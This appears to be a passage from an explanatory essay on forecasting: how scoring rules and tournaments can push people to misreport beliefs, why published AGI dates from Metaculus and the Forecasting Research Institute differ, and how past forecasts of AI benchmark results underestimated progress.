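If her credence is 30% and she says so, her chance is 91% if the event does not happen and 51% if it does, or 79% on average. If she says 50%, her chance is 75% in either case. Honesty raises her average chance by only four percentage points, and she may prefer the answer that gives her the same chance whatever happens. Saying 40% instead of 30% would lower her average chance by only one point.

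Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested this rule in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*. More participants misreported their beliefs when they were given detailed information about the payments, mostly by shifting their reports towards 50%. In a separate test, participants chose directly among the lotteries, and most did not pick the one that gave them the best chance of winning. Someone who thinks an event has a 30% chance may therefore report 50%, even though reporting 30% would give her the best chance of winning.

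Tournaments tend to push forecasts the other way. Suppose 100 people forecast five independent events, each with a 60% chance, and the lowest Brier score wins the only prize. If everyone honestly says 60%, they all tie, and each has a 1% chance of winning the prize in a draw. If one of them instead says 90% for every event, he wins outright whenever at least four happen. This raises his chance of the prize from 1% to 34%, even though it worsens his expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.33.

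Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler showed in 2007 that people who care about their rank have this incentive to exaggerate, even when a proper scoring rule determines the ranking. The incentive weakens as the number of questions grows. With 100 such events, the exaggerator would need more than 75 of them to happen, which has a chance below one in a thousand. The Good Judgment Project promoted the top 2% of each group, which might have encouraged some exaggeration, but each season had about 100 questions and the best forecasters mostly continued to perform well. An AI tournament with a dozen closely related questions would be much easier to win by exaggerating.

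### Dates for AGI

The lottery and the leaderboard provide little incentive on questions about AGI, because forecasters may wait years for their score. Published AGI dates also refer to different events. The table gives median dates from Metaculus in late July 2026 and from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which surveyed AI experts and superforecasters that April and May and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

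| Forecasters | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI: passes a conversation test, a language test and a school mathematics exam, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | "General" AI: passes a harder conversation test and tests of knowledge and programming, and can assemble a model car | October 2032 |
| FRI superforecasters | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
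| FRI experts | Same | 2050, if before 2100 |

The two questions use different criteria for AGI, so the 18-year gap between Metaculus's second date and the experts' doesn't measure how much the two groups disagree. An AI could pass all of Metaculus's tests and still be a worse lawyer than the top tenth of lawyers, or it could outperform every lawyer and accountant but fail Metaculus's tests because no robot could build the car. FRI's question also depends on whether most of its panellists agree that AGI exists, so forecasters have to predict the panellists' opinions as well as the technology.

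FRI's experts gave 2050 as their median date for AGI if it arrives before 2100, and their median probability that it will is 80%. These figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so the experts' unconditional median date must be later. The 40% is approximate because the two medians may come from different people.

Some of the remaining gap is probably real disagreement. People choose whether to answer a Metaculus question, and those who expect AGI soon may be more interested in answering. FRI selects its panel, but people who are good at building AI aren't necessarily good at forecasting it. Brier scores could distinguish forecasting skill from expertise in building AI if enough forecasts had settled.

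### How AI forecasts have fared

Some of the forecasts that have settled were far off. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid for forecasts on Hypermind of results on four AI tests a year ahead, with cash prizes for accuracy. The forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, to be 12.7%, but it was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. They were nearly right about a test of video recognition. Progress was a little slower than they expected on a test of whether image recognition could resist deliberate tampering.

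FRI has a longer record. In 2022 it ran a tournament for superforecasters and experts in several fields. The table shows the average probability each group gave to AI performing as well as it actually did by mid-2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
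| Gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' average probability would earn a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible, and the experts' would earn 0.84. None of these forecasters had money at stake on the answers, but Steinhardt's forecasters could win prizes and also underestimated progress on MATH.

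The four results are far from independent, since the same general improvement in language models raised all of them. If they amount to a single surprise, they favour the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios of the two columns would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. Across all the tournament's settled questions, including those on other subjects, FRI found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups.

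In the same tournament, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. FRI found no relationship between people's near-term accuracy and their estimates of such risks, so accuracy on the settled questions is little help in choosing between the two figures.

FRI wrote in 2026 that recent test results suggest the median expert on its newer panel is again substantially too cautious about AI progress. These results are good evidence about forecasts of test scores but weaker evidence about the 2050 date, because AI can reach high test scores long before it outperforms professionals in every occupation.

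Few forecasts made ten years ahead have resolved yet. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when AI would do various tasks better than people, and the summary of their paper lists six of the median dates: translation by 2024, school essays by 2026, truck driving by 2027, retail work by 2031, a bestselling book by 2049 and surgery by 2053. Only the first two dates have arrived. AI beat people at school essays before 2026, since teachers in a 2023 study by Steffen Herbold and colleagues rated ChatGPT's essays above those of school students. But even if the forecasts were unbiased, half of all events should happen before their median date, so one early arrival is very little evidence of a general bias.

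Repeated surveys also show how unstable such dates can be. In Grace's surveys, researchers gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2060 when asked in 2022, and by 2047 when asked in 2023. The date moved 13 years earlier in one year, while neither forecast was close to being settled.
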